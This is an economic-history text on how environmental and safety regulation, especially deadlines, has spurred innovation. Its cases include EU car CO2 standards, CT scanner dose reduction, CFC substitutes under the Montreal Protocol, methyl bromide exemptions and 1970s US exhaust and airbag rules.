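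### The Porter hypothesis

In 1991 the business economist Michael Porter argued that strict environmental standards can make firms more competitive by prompting them to innovate, provided the standards take account of costs and leave firms free to choose their technology. Economists now distinguish a weak form of this claim, that regulation leads firms to do more of certain kinds of innovation, from a strong form, that the gains from this innovation exceed the cost of complying.

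Most of the patent studies support the weak form. This is a modest claim, because a firm that must cut its pollution has an obvious reason to look for cheaper ways to do so, even if the rule leaves it poorer. Jaffe and Palmer's results support the weak form only in part, because research spending rose without a clear rise in patents.

A patent count cannot test the strong form, because it does not measure profits. The scrubber figures give a rough idea of how much more the strong form requires. An average scrubber cost about 3 million dollars a year to run. If each patent saved 4,077 dollars, 71 patents would save about 290,000 dollars, nearly a tenth of that amount. The utility would still pay the rest, a cost it would not have had without the regulation.

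The research could nevertheless be a good investment once scrubbers were compulsory. Popp estimates that a typical patent from before 1990 would save the industry about $6 million over the life of its scrubbers, compared with roughly $1.5 million of research spending per American patent. The estimate is rough because it assumes that every firm benefits equally. It supports the claim that regulation made the research worth doing, but not that regulation paid for itself.

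### Car standards and the time left to meet them

The scrubber mandate applied to power stations according to when construction began, so it set no deadline by which utilities needed a new technology. Standards for cars usually do set a deadline. Governments announce a target for the average carbon dioxide emissions of new cars, typically several years before manufacturers have to meet it.

Rozendaal and Vollebergh measure the strictness of an emissions target by subtracting it from the current average for new cars and dividing by the number of years remaining. In 2009 new cars in the European Union emitted an average of 145.7 grams per kilometre, and the EU set a target of 130 grams for 2015. Manufacturers therefore had to cut 15.7 grams in six years, or about 2.6 grams a year. The measure is zero if the target is voluntary or the average car already meets it.

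They applied this to patents held by 3,646 companies, individuals and other applicants between 2000 and 2016. To leave out trivial inventions, they counted only those with patent applications in Europe, the United States and Japan. They estimated each firm's exposure to a standard from where it had filed patents before 2000, and allowed for fuel taxes, fuel prices, research subsidies and the firm's earlier inventions. The elasticity for standards was 0.19, so a 10 per cent rise in one plus the strictness measure was associated with almost 2 per cent more clean patents. A 10 per cent rise in fuel tax was associated with almost 3 per cent more. The effect of standards was mainly on patents for electric and hydrogen cars.

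For a firm that sells only in Europe, moving the EU's 2015 deadline forward to 2012 would have doubled the required cut to about 5.2 grams a year. The estimate implies that this would have led to about 11 per cent more clean patents. In the model, keeping the 2015 deadline and lowering the target to about 114 grams would have had the same result. The formula assumes that a nearer date and a tougher target have the same effect whenever they require the same yearly cut, so the study does not test whether inventors respond to the date itself.

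The measure also rises as the deadline approaches if cars have not improved. A manufacturer might then do more research, or it might lobby for a postponement, as the models of regulatory hold-up predict. Rozendaal and Vollebergh have no data on lobbying, and they expect that leaving it out makes the effect of standards look smaller than it is, because a firm that succeeds in weakening a rule has less need to invent.

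Their estimates have other weaknesses. Nearly half the patent holders had no patents from before 2000, so Rozendaal and Vollebergh gave them the average exposure of the others. A harder problem is that a belief that electric cars were about to improve could have encouraged both stricter targets and more research. Rozendaal and Vollebergh think it unlikely that this happened, partly because manufacturers could have met the targets of the time with existing technology and ordinary engines. But if so, it is unclear why the targets would prompt research on electric cars. Firms may have expected tougher standards later. The European rules also let manufacturers count each very clean car as more than one when calculating their average emissions, which made such cars more valuable whatever the deadline.

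Two earlier studies had found that fuel-economy standards had no effect on clean patents. Rozendaal and Vollebergh explain that for much of the period those studies cover, the average manufacturer already met the standards. The earlier studies also measured the standards by their level, without accounting for how far cars were from meeting them or how long manufacturers had left to comply.

Gessner's *Environmental Regulation in the Car Industry and Technological Change Among Suppliers* uses records of who supplies whom. Suppliers whose customers came under more pressure from the European standard produced more inventions for low-emission and zero-emission cars. Manufacturers under more pressure were also more likely to take on new suppliers with expertise in cutting emissions. This fits the prediction that outside suppliers will do much of the research, but the study measures differences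 in strictness, not in dates.

None of these studies separates the effect of a deadline from the effect of strictness or price. Dugoua's ozone study and the work of Lee, Veloso and Hounshell on car-exhaust patents concern rules with deadlines, but both measure the response to the rule as a whole. Rozendaal and Vollebergh come closest, because their calculation includes the time left to comply, though only in combination with the target. The patent studies are therefore much stronger evidence that strict rules increase invention than that a fixed deadline brings it forward.

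### Displaced research

If a rule moves engineers from one useful project to another, counting only the new patents overstates what society gains. Rozendaal and Vollebergh found no evidence that standards reduced patents on conventional engines, but there was no strong reason to expect a fall, because better petrol engines also help a manufacturer meet an emissions target. They counted only patents on car technologies, so they would have missed cuts to a company's other research. Calel and Dechezleprêtre studied a wider range of technologies and found that the European carbon market did not reduce regulated firms' patents on other technologies.

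Popp and Newell (2012) found that companies that patented more alternative-energy technology patented less of other kinds. The pattern suggested that managers were moving research to where it would earn more, not that they were short of money for it. Later inventors also cited the alternative-energy patents more often than the same firms' other patents, so the new research may have been more valuable than what it replaced. Popp and Newell found no sign that energy research drew resources away from other sectors. Some displacement within firms seems likely, but these studies do not suggest that it cancels the gain.

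### Safety research after the CT accidents

Most patent studies concern pollution, but Galasso and Luo (2019), in *Risk-Mitigating Technologies*, examine safety research after a public scare. The scare involved CT scanners, which build detailed pictures of the body from X-rays taken at many angles and give patients far more radiation than an ordinary X-ray does. In October 2009 a Los Angeles hospital disclosed that it had given 206 patients up to eight times the normal dose because staff had set a scanner wrongly. Newspapers covered this and similar accidents for the next two years.

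Galasso and Luo divided patents on radiation imaging into 140 narrow categories. Eight covered ways of reducing radiation risk, such as shielding and exposure control, and the other 132 served as a control group. From 2010 to 2015, the number of patents in the eight safety categories was about 110 per cent higher than expected from the control group. Manufacturers also submitted about 30 per cent more radiation-imaging devices to the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) than expected from a comparison with other devices, and products whose summaries mentioned radiation dose accounted for most of the increase.

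The estimate is imprecise because there are only eight safety categories. It may also exaggerate the rise, since firms could have moved engineers into safety from the control categories, but patents in the control categories stayed roughly stable. When Galasso and Luo used more distant medical technologies as controls, the increase was between 56 and 87 per cent. It fell to 36 per cent when they compared safety patents with patents for medical implants and excluded every company that patented in both fields, which removed more than half of the safety patents.

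Some of the new safety measures were simple, such as dose displays and warnings when the dose was too high. The FDA recommended such features, and the industry association wrote them into its standards. Manufacturers also revived iterative reconstruction, a way of constructing the image that can reduce the dose by up to 90 per cent. They had shelved it in the 1970s because a computer then needed about 45 minutes to produce one slice of the image. The method went well beyond the FDA's recommendations, so Galasso and Luo doubt that regulation was the main cause of the research.

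The study instead attributes the manufacturers' research to buyers' fear of radiation. After 2010 doctors ordered about 20 per cent fewer high-radiation scans for older Americans than the trend in other scans would predict, while hospitals became more likely to replace or upgrade their CT scanners. Doctors' and hospital managers' wish to avoid lawsuits over accidents probably contributed, though the study does not separate this motive from concern for patients. Manufacturers therefore began the research in response to worried customers, without a legal deadline.

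Galasso and Luo counted patents, products, scans and equipment upgrades, but did not measure the doses patients received. Iterative reconstruction was at first slower than the usual method and made images look artificially smooth. By one estimate, radiologists needed about 90 days to get used to these images.

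## Chlorofluorocarbons and methyl bromide under the ozone treaty

The Montreal Protocol of 1987, the treaty that protects the ozone layer, set deadlines for chemical companies to cut production of chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs). Governments tightened those deadlines twice in the next five years. Chemists had already identified the most promising substitutes, so a researcher can search old patents for their names to see when firms were working on them. The industry's abandoned search for substitutes in the 1970s also gives a rough idea of what it might have done without a treaty.

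CFCs contain only carbon, chlorine and fluorine. They are cheap and stable, do not burn and have low toxicity, so manufacturers used them to cool refrigerators, blow foam, clean circuit boards and propel sprays. In 1974 the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland proposed that CFCs drift into the upper atmosphere and release chlorine that destroys ozone. The chlorine is a catalyst, so one atom can destroy many ozone molecules. A thinner ozone layer lets through more ultraviolet light, which causes skin cancer and cataracts.

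### Research that stopped and started again

American companies gave up CFCs first in spray cans. Johnson Wax, a maker of household products, announced in 1975 that it would stop using them. Other brands followed, and Congress banned most of the remaining use from 1978. According to *There's Money in the Air* (Maxwell and Briscoe, 1997), DuPont, the world's largest CFC producer, had no time to bring a less harmful propellant to market. Manufacturers switched to pump sprays and other cheap alternatives. Dugoua found few patents from those years on the chemicals that later replaced CFCs in other products, so the spray-can ban seems to have prompted little research on those substitutes.

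Refrigerators and air conditioners were harder because they needed a different coolant. DuPont started a research programme in the mid-1970s, and Falkner, in *The Business of Ozone Layer Protection*, puts its spending at about 70 million dollars by the end of the decade. The company published its findings in 1980. Several compounds looked environmentally safe and had the right physical properties for some uses, but they cost more than CFCs, and others were too toxic.

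In 1980 the EPA proposed extending its rules beyond spray cans. CFC producers and users formed a lobby group, the Alliance for Responsible CFC Policy, to resist the proposal, and the administration that took office in 1981 had little interest in new regulation. DuPont stopped funding its substitutes programme. Richard Heckert, later its chairman, wrote that the substitutes "could never hope to compete because they were more expensive". In 1982 and 1983 the National Academy of Sciences lowered its forecast of ozone loss from 10–15 per cent to 2–4 per cent. Most companies had stopped their research before these forecasts appeared, so the forecasts do not explain why it ended, though they may explain why nobody restarted it.

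In 1985 British scientists reported a severe springtime loss of ozone over Antarctica, which newspapers called the ozone hole. CFC use was also growing again, because growth in refrigeration, car air conditioning and foam had more than offset the decline in sprays. In June 1986 two DuPont scientists, Joe Steed and Mac McFarland, modelled the effect of this growth and found significant ozone loss in almost every scenario. Steed and the director of the industry alliance believed that the United States would impose strict rules unless the industry acted.

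That September DuPont publicly supported an international limit on CFC emissions. It said substitutes were lacking because neither the market nor regulators had provided incentives for them. With the right incentives, the company thought it could introduce substitutes in volume in roughly five years, including time for toxicity tests, new factories and changes to customers' equipment.

DuPont also revived its research in 1986, a year before the treaty. It committed more than $30 million in 1988 and more than $45 million in 1989, compared with an average of about $14 million a year in the late 1970s, before adjusting for inflation. DuPont therefore spent heavily when it expected regulation, stopped when regulation seemed less likely, and started again before any government had fixed a date.

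The treaty of September 1987 required rich countries to halve their production of five CFCs by 1998. It also restricted trade with countries that did not join, which made the targets more credible because a producer could not move abroad and export to its old customers. Six months later an international scientific panel reported that ozone was already thinning over the northern hemisphere. Within days DuPont announced that it would stop making CFCs. Governments agreed in London in June 1990 to end production by 2000, and in Copenhagen in November 1992 they brought the date forward to 1996.

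### Counting the patents

Dugoua searched the abstracts and summaries of about 2.6 million American patents for the names of 14 substitutes. The search was laborious because one substitute, HCFC-22, has 39 other names. She found 3,270 patents and 1,926 scientific articles that mentioned at least one of the substitutes. Companies held more than 96 per cent of the patents.

From her control list of hazardous air pollutants, such as benzene and formaldehyde, she excluded those that appeared in patents more than ten times as often as the average substitute. From the rest she chose the 28 whose patent counts had followed the most similar trend before 1987. Economists call the comparison difference-in-differences, because it subtracts the change in one group from the change in the other. In simplified notation, her calculation is

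N(*m*,*t*) = a(*m*) + b(*t*) + β × S(*m*) × P(*t*) + c(*t*) × X(*m*,*t*) + e(*m*,*t*)

N is the number of patents that mention chemical *m* in year *t*. The term a(*m*) accounts for chemicals that always attract many patents, and b(*t*) for years in which inventors patented more of everything. S equals 1 for a substitute and 0 for a control chemical, and P equals 1 after 1987 and 0 before. The main quantity is β, the number of extra patents per substitute per year after the treaty, and e is the variation that the other terms don't explain.

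Growing demand for a particular kind of product, such as plastics, could also have increased demand for the substitutes. To account for this, Dugoua used a topic model, a statistical method that identifies groups of words that tend to occur in the same documents. One of the 20 groups in the patents included "polymer", "catalyst" and "carbon". She calculated how much of the text about each chemical belonged to each group and adjusted for these shares when comparing the chemicals.

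Dugoua published the study in the *Review of Economics and Statistics* in 2025. Her manuscript, dated three days before the journal accepted the study in June 2023, gives β as about 21 extra patents per substitute per year between 1988 and 1992. That is a rise of almost 400 per cent from the pre-treaty average of 5.4. Scientific articles rose by 576 per cent. The manuscript's introduction and the 2021 working paper both give 500 per cent for articles, which looks like a loose rounding of the same result.

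Including the topic shares barely changes the patent estimate, which is 21.4 without them and 21.1 with them. The choice of years matters more. A chemical has no topic shares in a year when no patent mentions it, so Dugoua's preferred calculation leaves such years out. Including those years lowers the estimate to 16.5 extra patents per substitute, an increase of about 300 per cent over the same starting average. For articles, the equivalent increase is about 350 per cent.

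Double counting also makes these figures look large. A patent that mentions three substitutes counts three times, and nearly 40 per cent of the patents mention more than one. Dugoua's second method counts each patent once and compares the total with the synthetic control, which she built from 30 of the pollutants. By this method there were 84 extra patents and 49 extra articles a year, increases of 135 and 177 per cent. She then repeated the calculation for each of the control chemicals as if the treaty had applied to it, and most showed a smaller change than the real substitutes did. The 135 per cent figure is probably the better guide to how much more research firms did, because it counts each invention only once.

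Patents on the substitutes were clearly above the comparison group from 1989 and kept rising. Articles were clearly above it from 1990 by the first method and from 1992 by the second. The increase in patents began before the London meeting set a date for ending production, so the stricter deadline cannot have started the increase, though it may have sustained it. Dugoua's estimate covers the whole period to 1992, so it includes the effects of the London agreement and the American law of 1990 that implemented the treaty. It also includes any effect of the scientific findings of March 1988, because they made CFC substitutes more attractive without affecting the control chemicals.

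Of the 566 firms that obtained patents on the substitutes after 1987, 87 per cent had never done so before, and these newcomers obtained 43 per cent of the patents. DuPont and another American producer, Allied, were still the most active and the quickest to file. The theory of hold-up predicts that firms will wait if they trust their rivals to wait too, but no CFC producer could safely assume that while hundreds of firms were filing patents.

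### Whether the substitutes already existed

Many writers give the treaty less credit, arguing that it succeeded because the industry already had substitutes and only needed an excuse to sell them. Dialogue Earth, an environmental news site, points out that DuPont identified HFC-134a as a replacement coolant in 1976 and patented a way of making it in 1980. The company also applied for more than 20 patents on alternatives shortly before and after the treaty. In 1986, European producers feared that DuPont supported regulation because it had made a breakthrough on substitutes.

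Chemists already knew of possible substitutes for CFCs. They knew that a good substitute would have to resemble a CFC but contain less chlorine. CFC-12, the usual coolant, has two chlorine atoms. Replacing one with hydrogen gives HCFC-22, a hydrochlorofluorocarbon, which does less damage to ozone. Replacing both gives HFC-32, a hydrofluorocarbon, which has no chlorine and so does not destroy ozone as CFCs do. Inventors had patented uses for such compounds in the 1930s, and by the 1980s factories were already making HCFC-22 on a large scale.

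But before refrigerator makers could buy a coolant that worked in the laboratory, companies still had to find an affordable way to make it in bulk, test whether it was poisonous, and adapt compressors and lubricants to it. In 1988 observers did not expect commercial production of HFC-134a before 1993, but a year later DuPont said it would start by the end of 1990. Patents that mention HFC-134a rose from about one a year before the treaty to about 30 a year between 1987 and 1990. Those on HCFC-123, a candidate for large cooling systems, rose from fewer than three to more than 22. Firms would probably not have needed so many new inventions if the 1980 patent had solved the problem.

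Dugoua found no spike in patents, even in monthly data, which counts against the idea that firms had hidden finished substitutes. She assumes, based on Edward Parson's history of the ozone treaty, that such secrets were hard to keep. To prove that a substitute worked, a chemical company had to test it with customers, such as electronics firms that cleaned circuit boards with CFCs, so outsiders would have learned of it. Within weeks of the signing, DuPont and Allied did file some patents that later inventors cited heavily, so they probably had a head start. But most of their highly cited patents date from 1989 to 1991.

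In a subtler version of the rival account, Maxwell and Briscoe think DuPont supported the treaty largely because it expected to profit. CFCs had become a poor business after the spray-can ban left American factories with too much capacity, and prices had barely kept up with inflation for a decade. The substitutes would sell for five to ten times as much as the common CFCs, and they were so difficult to make that only a few large companies could compete. Customers would accept the price because the coolant was a small part of the cost of a refrigerator. But nobody would pay it while CFCs were still on sale, so DuPont needed governments to take them off the market.

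This account weakens the idea that governments forced research on an unwilling industry. But the profits Maxwell and Briscoe describe depended on regulation, so the account does not show that the research would have happened anyway. Their evidence is fairly consistent with Dugoua's. By 1986 DuPont knew which molecules to pursue and believed it would be good at developing them, and the prospect of a ban made them worth paying to develop.

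Falkner makes a stronger objection to giving the later deadlines much credit, arguing that governments tightened the treaty after companies had shown they could meet stricter targets. DuPont announced its plan to stop making CFCs two years before governments agreed to a full phase-out. In April 1989 the German producer Hoechst promised to stop by 1995, and Germany then pressed the rest of Europe to move faster. A panel of technical experts, including people from industry, reported in 1991 that rich countries could eliminate almost all CFC use between 1995 and 1997, and the following year governments chose 1996 as the deadline.

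Dugoua agrees that technology influenced the targets, but she thinks the targets also influenced technology. In her account, a modest first target led firms to do research, the research reduced the expected cost of going further, and governments could then agree on a stricter target. On either view, the industry's success in meeting the 1996 deadline is weak evidence that the deadline sped up research, since governments picked a date they believed was feasible. The rise in patents soon after the first treaty is better evidence, because in 1987 both producers and users thought a complete phase-out was impossible.

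### Testing whether the substitutes were safe

The CFC producers started two joint safety programmes in late 1987 and early 1988, within months of the treaty's signing. The Program for Alternative Fluorocarbon Toxicity Testing (PAFT) studied whether the substitutes were poisonous, and the Alternative Fluorocarbons Environmental Acceptability Study (AFEAS) studied what would happen to them in the atmosphere. Thirteen producers from around the world founded the programmes, and by the mid-1990s there were seventeen members. They shared the cost of tests that each would otherwise have repeated, while competing to build factories. The members had strong reasons to want quick results, since none could sell a coolant that customers thought might be dangerous. Their situation differed from that in some earlier models of regulation, where joint research can become a way for firms to avoid doing research.

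AFEAS issued a report on the atmospheric behaviour of 12 candidate substitutes in December 1988. PAFT's work took longer, because a cancer test exposes rats to a chemical for about two years and pathologists must then examine the tissue. Its first tests covered HFC-134a and HCFC-123. HFC-134a had low toxicity, and manufacturers adopted it widely in refrigerators and cars. In 1991 the researchers reported benign tumours in rats that had breathed HCFC-123 for two years. In response, DuPont lowered its recommended limit for workers from 100 parts per million to 10, though it later raised the limit again. Companies kept using HCFC-123 in large cooling systems, where trained staff could control leaks.

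*Stratospheric Ozone* (1989), a report by Congress's auditors at the General Accounting Office (GAO), reported that the coming rules had led producers to speed up work on safe substitutes, but that companies could sell most of the leading candidates without an EPA safety review. The law required a review for new chemicals, but most of the candidates were already on the government's list of existing ones. The EPA asked producers to share their unpublished tests voluntarily, although an earlier voluntary request had produced incomplete data. The GAO recommended that the agency use its legal powers to demand the studies and to require notice before anyone put an existing chemical to a major new use.

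The Programme for Alternative Fluorocarbon Toxicity Testing (PAFT) is good evidence that a deadline can bring safety research forward. DuPont had done some toxicity work in the 1970s, but companies had little reason to spend years testing chemicals they did not expect to sell. However, the producers ran the tests themselves, and a producer that has already committed money to a factory has an interest in a favourable result.

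The substitutes also had environmental problems that toxicity tests could not reveal. HCFCs still contain chlorine, and scientists warned in 1988 that HCFC-22 might soon become unacceptable, but companies expanded its production. In 1990 a DuPont witness told Congress that even the possibility of restrictions on HCFCs would discourage investment in them and lead users to keep their CFCs longer. Congress scheduled an eventual ban anyway. By 1995 governments had agreed that rich countries should end most HCFC use by 2020, with ten more years for servicing old equipment. HFC-134a does not destroy ozone but is a powerful greenhouse gas. The research that the treaty encouraged helped protect the ozone layer but left later governments with more chemicals to phase out.

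### How users responded to the same dates

Firms that bought CFCs reacted to the treaty in very different ways. Electronics manufacturers used a solvent called CFC-113 to clean circuit boards, and at first they insisted they could not do without it. The American military required it in its contracts, and chemical companies warned that it would be the hardest CFC to replace. In 1988 the telephone company AT&T and a small chemical firm, Petroferm, announced that a cleaner made from natural ingredients could clean the boards instead. Other firms found ways to clean with water or changed their soldering so that the boards needed no cleaning. World consumption of CFC-113 fell from 276,700 tonnes in 1988 to 126,500 in 1992.

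An environmental manager at a large electronics firm told Maxwell and Briscoe that the company saw a ban coming and preferred to move "at our own pace". DuPont had planned to sell such firms a new solvent, but their success in moving away from CFCs destroyed the most profitable part of its remaining CFC business. A count of patents on substitute chemicals would miss most of this work.

Refrigeration and air-conditioning firms waited to replace ozone-depleting chemicals, and their use of them rose from about 420,000 tonnes in 1985 to more than 480,000 in 1990. Replacement was technically difficult because a coolant has to stay inside a sealed machine for years and suit its compressor. But Falkner also blames the firms' close ties with the chemical companies, which led them to wait for a new fluid instead of redesigning their products. American carmakers did not plan to introduce air conditioners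 that used HFC-134a until 1994. DuPont intended to stop making CFCs that year, which would have left the owners of 140 million cars short of coolant for repairs. The US government asked DuPont to continue for another year, and it agreed.

In 1992 the environmental group Greenpeace persuaded a nearly bankrupt East German manufacturer to build ten refrigerators cooled by hydrocarbons, cheap gases related to camping stove fuel. Germany's established manufacturers campaigned against the idea, then adopted it when customers took an interest. By 1996 about 90 per cent of the German market for household refrigerators used hydrocarbons. The technology made little progress in the United States because of safety rules on flammable coolants and because manufacturers had already invested in HFC-134a.

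The deadline did not determine which solution each industry chose or how soon it began. Electronics firms were accustomed to redesigning their processes every few years and used CFC-113 only as a cleaning fluid, while refrigerator makers had built their product around the coolant. These circumstances may explain more of the difference in their responses than beliefs about enforcement, because both industries faced the same risk that governments would enforce the treaty.

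### Methyl bromide and the critical-use exemption

Methyl bromide is a gas that farmers inject into soil before planting to kill fungi, worms and weeds. Strawberry growers in California and tomato growers in Florida relied on it heavily, and food companies used it to fumigate flour mills and stored grain. It also destroys ozone. Governments added it to the treaty in 1992, starting with a freeze on production, and agreed in 1995 to end its use in rich countries by 2010. In 1997 they brought the date forward to 2005, with interim cuts of 25, 50 and 70 per cent.

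American growers had reason to doubt the deadline for ending methyl bromide use. The EPA had scheduled a national ban for 2001, but in 1998 Congress told the agency to wait until 2005 to match the treaty. The treaty also allowed countries to ask for critical-use exemptions after 2005. An applicant had to show that it had no technically and economically feasible alternative, and that losing methyl bromide would significantly disrupt the market. It also had to show that it was trying to develop and adopt alternatives, a condition meant to stop an exemption from becoming a reason to abandon research.

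The United States used about 25,500 tonnes of methyl bromide in 1991, the baseline year for the treaty's cuts. The treaty's other governments approved the following American exemptions, in rounded figures.

| Year | Tonnes | Year | Tonnes |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2005 | 9,600 | 2011 | 2,100 |
| 2006 | 8,100 | 2012 | 1,000 |
| 2007 | 6,700 | 2013 | 560 |
| 2008 | 5,400 | 2014 | 440 |
| 2009 | 4,300 | 2015 | 380 |
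| 2010 | 3,200 | 2016 | 230 |

The exemption for 2005 was 37 per cent of the 1991 amount. The treaty had allowed only 30 per cent in each of the two years before the ban was due to begin, so the nominal limit rose when the deadline arrived. However, governments required the growers to take part of the 2005 amount from existing stocks.

Researchers had been working on alternatives to methyl bromide for years by then, and American scientists had held an annual conference on them since 1994. They tested other fumigants, such as chloropicrin and 1,3-dichloropropene, often in combination, and covered the soil with less permeable plastic so that a smaller dose would work. They tried steam, heating the soil under clear plastic in the sun, and grafting vegetables onto disease-resistant roots. Many of these methods worked well in some fields and badly in others, depending on the soil, weather and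 pests. California limited how much 1,3-dichloropropene farmers could use in any one area because it can cause cancer.

Methyl iodide was the closest thing to a direct replacement for methyl bromide. Scientists at the University of California, Riverside, proposed it in the 1990s because it kills much the same pests but breaks down within days, before much of it can reach the ozone layer. It is also highly toxic. More than 50 scientists, including several Nobel laureates, urged the EPA not to approve it, but the agency approved it in 2007. California followed in late 2010 and allowed higher exposures than its scientific reviewers had advised. Environmental and farmworkers' groups sued, few growers bought it, and in March 2012 the manufacturer, Arysta LifeScience, withdrew it from the American market, saying it was not economically viable.

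Arysta's product failed partly because it endangered farmworkers and neighbours, which changing the exemptions would not have fixed. But the exemptions also kept methyl bromide on sale, and growers who could still buy the familiar product had less reason to try an expensive and unpopular one. Inventors face the same difficulty when a government issues cheap pollution permits.

The sociologist Brian Gareau blames politics for the delay. He argues that the American government used the exemptions to protect its strawberry industry from foreign competition, and that the treaty's members gave growers' profits more weight than they had given the interests of CFC users. Experience in Europe lends his argument some support. The European Union, which includes large strawberry and tomato growers in Spain and Italy, had exemptions for about 4,400 tonnes in 2005 and only about 250 in 2008, after which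 it asked for none, while American growers were still getting thousands of tonnes. The comparison is imperfect, since European farmers had different soils and different rules about other fumigants, but it suggests that the American exemptions went beyond what the technical problem required.

Replacing methyl bromide was harder than replacing most CFCs. A substitute, too, is a poison that people release into the ground near farms and houses, so regulators have to examine it as a pesticide. The users were thousands of farmers who did no research of their own. Methyl bromide also had no dominant producer that, like DuPont with CFCs, wanted the ban because it expected to earn more from the substitute than from the old product.

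No study has compared research on methyl bromide with research on similar pesticides that faced no ban, as Dugoua did for CFCs, so the effect of the exemptions on research remains uncertain. The exemptions probably delayed the switch to alternatives more than their invention. Before 2005, scientists had already tested most of the methods that growers later adopted. American use of methyl bromide then fell by almost 98 per cent in eleven years, without any single new product to replace it.

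The treaty lets countries use unlimited amounts of methyl bromide to treat goods for export and kill foreign pests in cargo, with no deadline for ending it. Worldwide, this use stayed at roughly 10,000 tonnes a year for about two decades while farmers were giving the chemical up. Importing countries often insist on methyl bromide because they trust it to kill nearly every insect, so these users had less freedom to switch than farmers did, and they had no deadline for agreeing on an alternative with those countries.

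## American rules on car exhaust and airbags in the 1970s

In 1970 the federal government gave American carmakers two deadlines for equipment that nobody yet mass-produced. DuPont had supported a ban on CFCs because it expected to profit from the substitutes, but the carmakers had no prospect of profiting from this equipment. The Clean Air Act amendments of 1970 required them to cut hydrocarbons (unburned fuel) and carbon monoxide in the exhaust of new cars by 90 per cent by 1975, and nitrogen oxides by 90 per cent by 1976. A separate safety rule required passive restraints, which protect people in a crash without their having to do anything, for front-seat occupants by July 1973 and for every seat a year later. The officials who wrote the rule expected carmakers to meet it with airbags.

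Most new cars had catalytic converters by 1975, but airbags did not become standard equipment until the late 1980s. Lee, Hounshell and Veloso (2007), in *Innovation and Technology Policy*, describe the exhaust and airbag rules as close to an ideal natural experiment, because the same companies fought both. The comparison rules out explanations based on the carmakers' size or their general dislike of regulation. But the rules also differed in their technology, the agency that enforced them and how drivers reacted, and two cases are too few to separate these influences cleanly.

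### The catalytic converter

Carmakers had met California's first exhaust standards in the 1960s mainly by adjusting their engines, and some thought that was enough. Johnson's *Environmental regulation and technological development in the U.S. auto industry* (2016) describes a paper titled "We've done the job—What's next?", which Charles Heinen, Chrysler's director of emission control, gave to other engineers in January 1969. Heinen doubted that exhaust was a serious danger to health, opposed catalytic devices and estimated that developing further controls would cost 10 billion dollars. Congress passed the 90 per cent cuts the following year. *Regulatory Background on the U.S. Mobile Source Emission Control Program*, a history by MECA, the trade association of emission-control manufacturers, notes that lawmakers knew the technology to meet them did not exist. Lee Iacocca, then a Ford executive,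 warned of "irreparable damage to the American economy".

The new limits were 0.41 grams of hydrocarbons, 3.4 grams of carbon monoxide and 0.4 grams of nitrogen oxides per mile. Engineers could not easily meet all three by adjusting the engine, because hotter combustion leaves fewer unburned hydrocarbons but produces more nitrogen oxides.

A catalytic converter cleans the exhaust after it leaves the engine. The gases pass over a ceramic material coated with a metal such as platinum, which speeds up chemical reactions without being used up. The first type, the oxidation converter, turns carbon monoxide into carbon dioxide, and unburned fuel into carbon dioxide and water. A three-way converter also splits nitrogen oxides into nitrogen and oxygen, but it works well only if the engine gets air and fuel in almost exactly the right proportion. It therefore needs an exhaust sensor and electronics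 that keep correcting the mixture.

Lead in petrol was a further obstacle because it ruins converters. Oil companies added it to stop engines knocking, and carmakers could not remove it themselves, so the government had to negotiate with both industries. Johnson writes that none of the three was satisfied with the result. *Policy Evolution Under the Clean Air Act* dates the rules requiring unleaded petrol for cars with converters to 1974, only a year before the converters went on sale. Without these rules on the oil industry, the carmakers' main way of meeting their deadline would have failed.

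The government postponed the full 90 per cent cuts but set interim standards for 1975, which most manufacturers met with oxidation converters. Because the law specified an emission limit rather than a device, companies could try other methods. Honda introduced an engine that burned its fuel more cleanly, and Chrysler introduced one that ran on a mixture with less fuel and more air. In 1977 Congress moved the hydrocarbon deadline to 1980 and the carbon monoxide and nitrogen oxide deadlines to 1981, and relaxed the nitrogen oxide limit to 1 gram per mile. Carmakers met these standards with three-way converters and electronic controls. The original nitrogen oxide limit of 0.4 grams per mile took effect in 1994, eighteen years after its original deadline.

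### The suspension hearings

The 1970 law let the head of the EPA suspend the standards for one year if carmakers could not meet them. To decide, he needed to know how far the technology had advanced, but Vinsel argues in *Establishing the State of the Art* that nobody knew. A 1969 consent decree, a court-approved settlement of the government's collusion case, had barred the carmakers from sharing research on emission controls, so each company knew only its own results. Between 1972 and 1975 EPA staff assessed the technology themselves and held hearings, and Vinsel credits them with establishing what the industry could do.

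The EPA refused the first requests for a suspension in 1972. The carmakers appealed, and early in 1973 a federal court sent the decision back, finding that the agency had not adequately justified its prediction that the technology would be ready. Much of the difficulty was durability, because the law required the controls to keep working for five years or 50,000 miles, and a converter that passed when new might fail long before then.

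EPA's *Decision of the Administrator* (April 1973) ruled on requests from American Motors, Chrysler, Ford, General Motors (GM) and International Harvester for an extra year to make the full cuts in hydrocarbons and carbon monoxide. The administrator, William Ruckelshaus, granted the year but set interim standards for 1975, with stricter limits in California. In 1975 the agency postponed the full cuts again, to 1978. By then officials were concerned about the safety of the catalytic converter itself, which turned some of the sulphur in petrol into sulphuric acid. The danger later proved smaller than they had feared.

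The hearings made it harder for carmakers to win a postponement by holding back on research, as the industry does in Yao's model. Under the 1970 law, a company that wanted a suspension had to show that it had made every good-faith effort to comply, which meant opening its research to officials who were also examining its competitors' work. The consent decree probably helped too, because it kept carmakers from comparing results, so they could not easily assure one another that nobody was close to a solution. It may also have wasted effort by making several companies solve the same problems separately.

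Suppliers gave the government another reason to doubt claims that the task was impossible. Engelhard, W.R. Grace and Universal Oil Products worked on catalysts, and Corning made the ceramic honeycomb that carried them. These companies stood to gain a large new market if the standards took effect. *Linking Induced Technological Change, Competitiveness and Environmental Regulation* (Lee, Veloso and Hounshell, 2007) attributes 1,153 patents on emission control to suppliers and 954 to carmakers. Suppliers and carmakers had to work together because the converter had to suit the engine. Ford chose a single ceramic block, while GM chose a container of coated pellets.

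### The airbag rule

By 1970 almost four in five American vehicles had seat belts, but only 25 to 30 per cent of motorists wore them. An automatic restraint would protect the rest. The safety agency, now called the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), set a standard based on the forces acting on a test dummy 5 feet 9 inches tall. The restraint had to protect the dummy when a car hit a barrier head-on, or at an angle of up to 30 degrees, at any speed up to 30 miles an hour.

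In airbags of the time, according to Rothberg's *The U.S. Government's Automotive Safety Program* (1976), a sensor detected the car's sudden slowing and opened valves that released compressed nitrogen into folded cloth bags. In a more severe crash, a small explosive charge added more gas. The whole process had to take about 55 thousandths of a second, and the device had to work after years without use and never go off by mistake. Rothberg cites an industry specialist who calculated that even if 99.4 per cent of airbags were reliable, 66,000 cars a year would leave the factory with a defective one.

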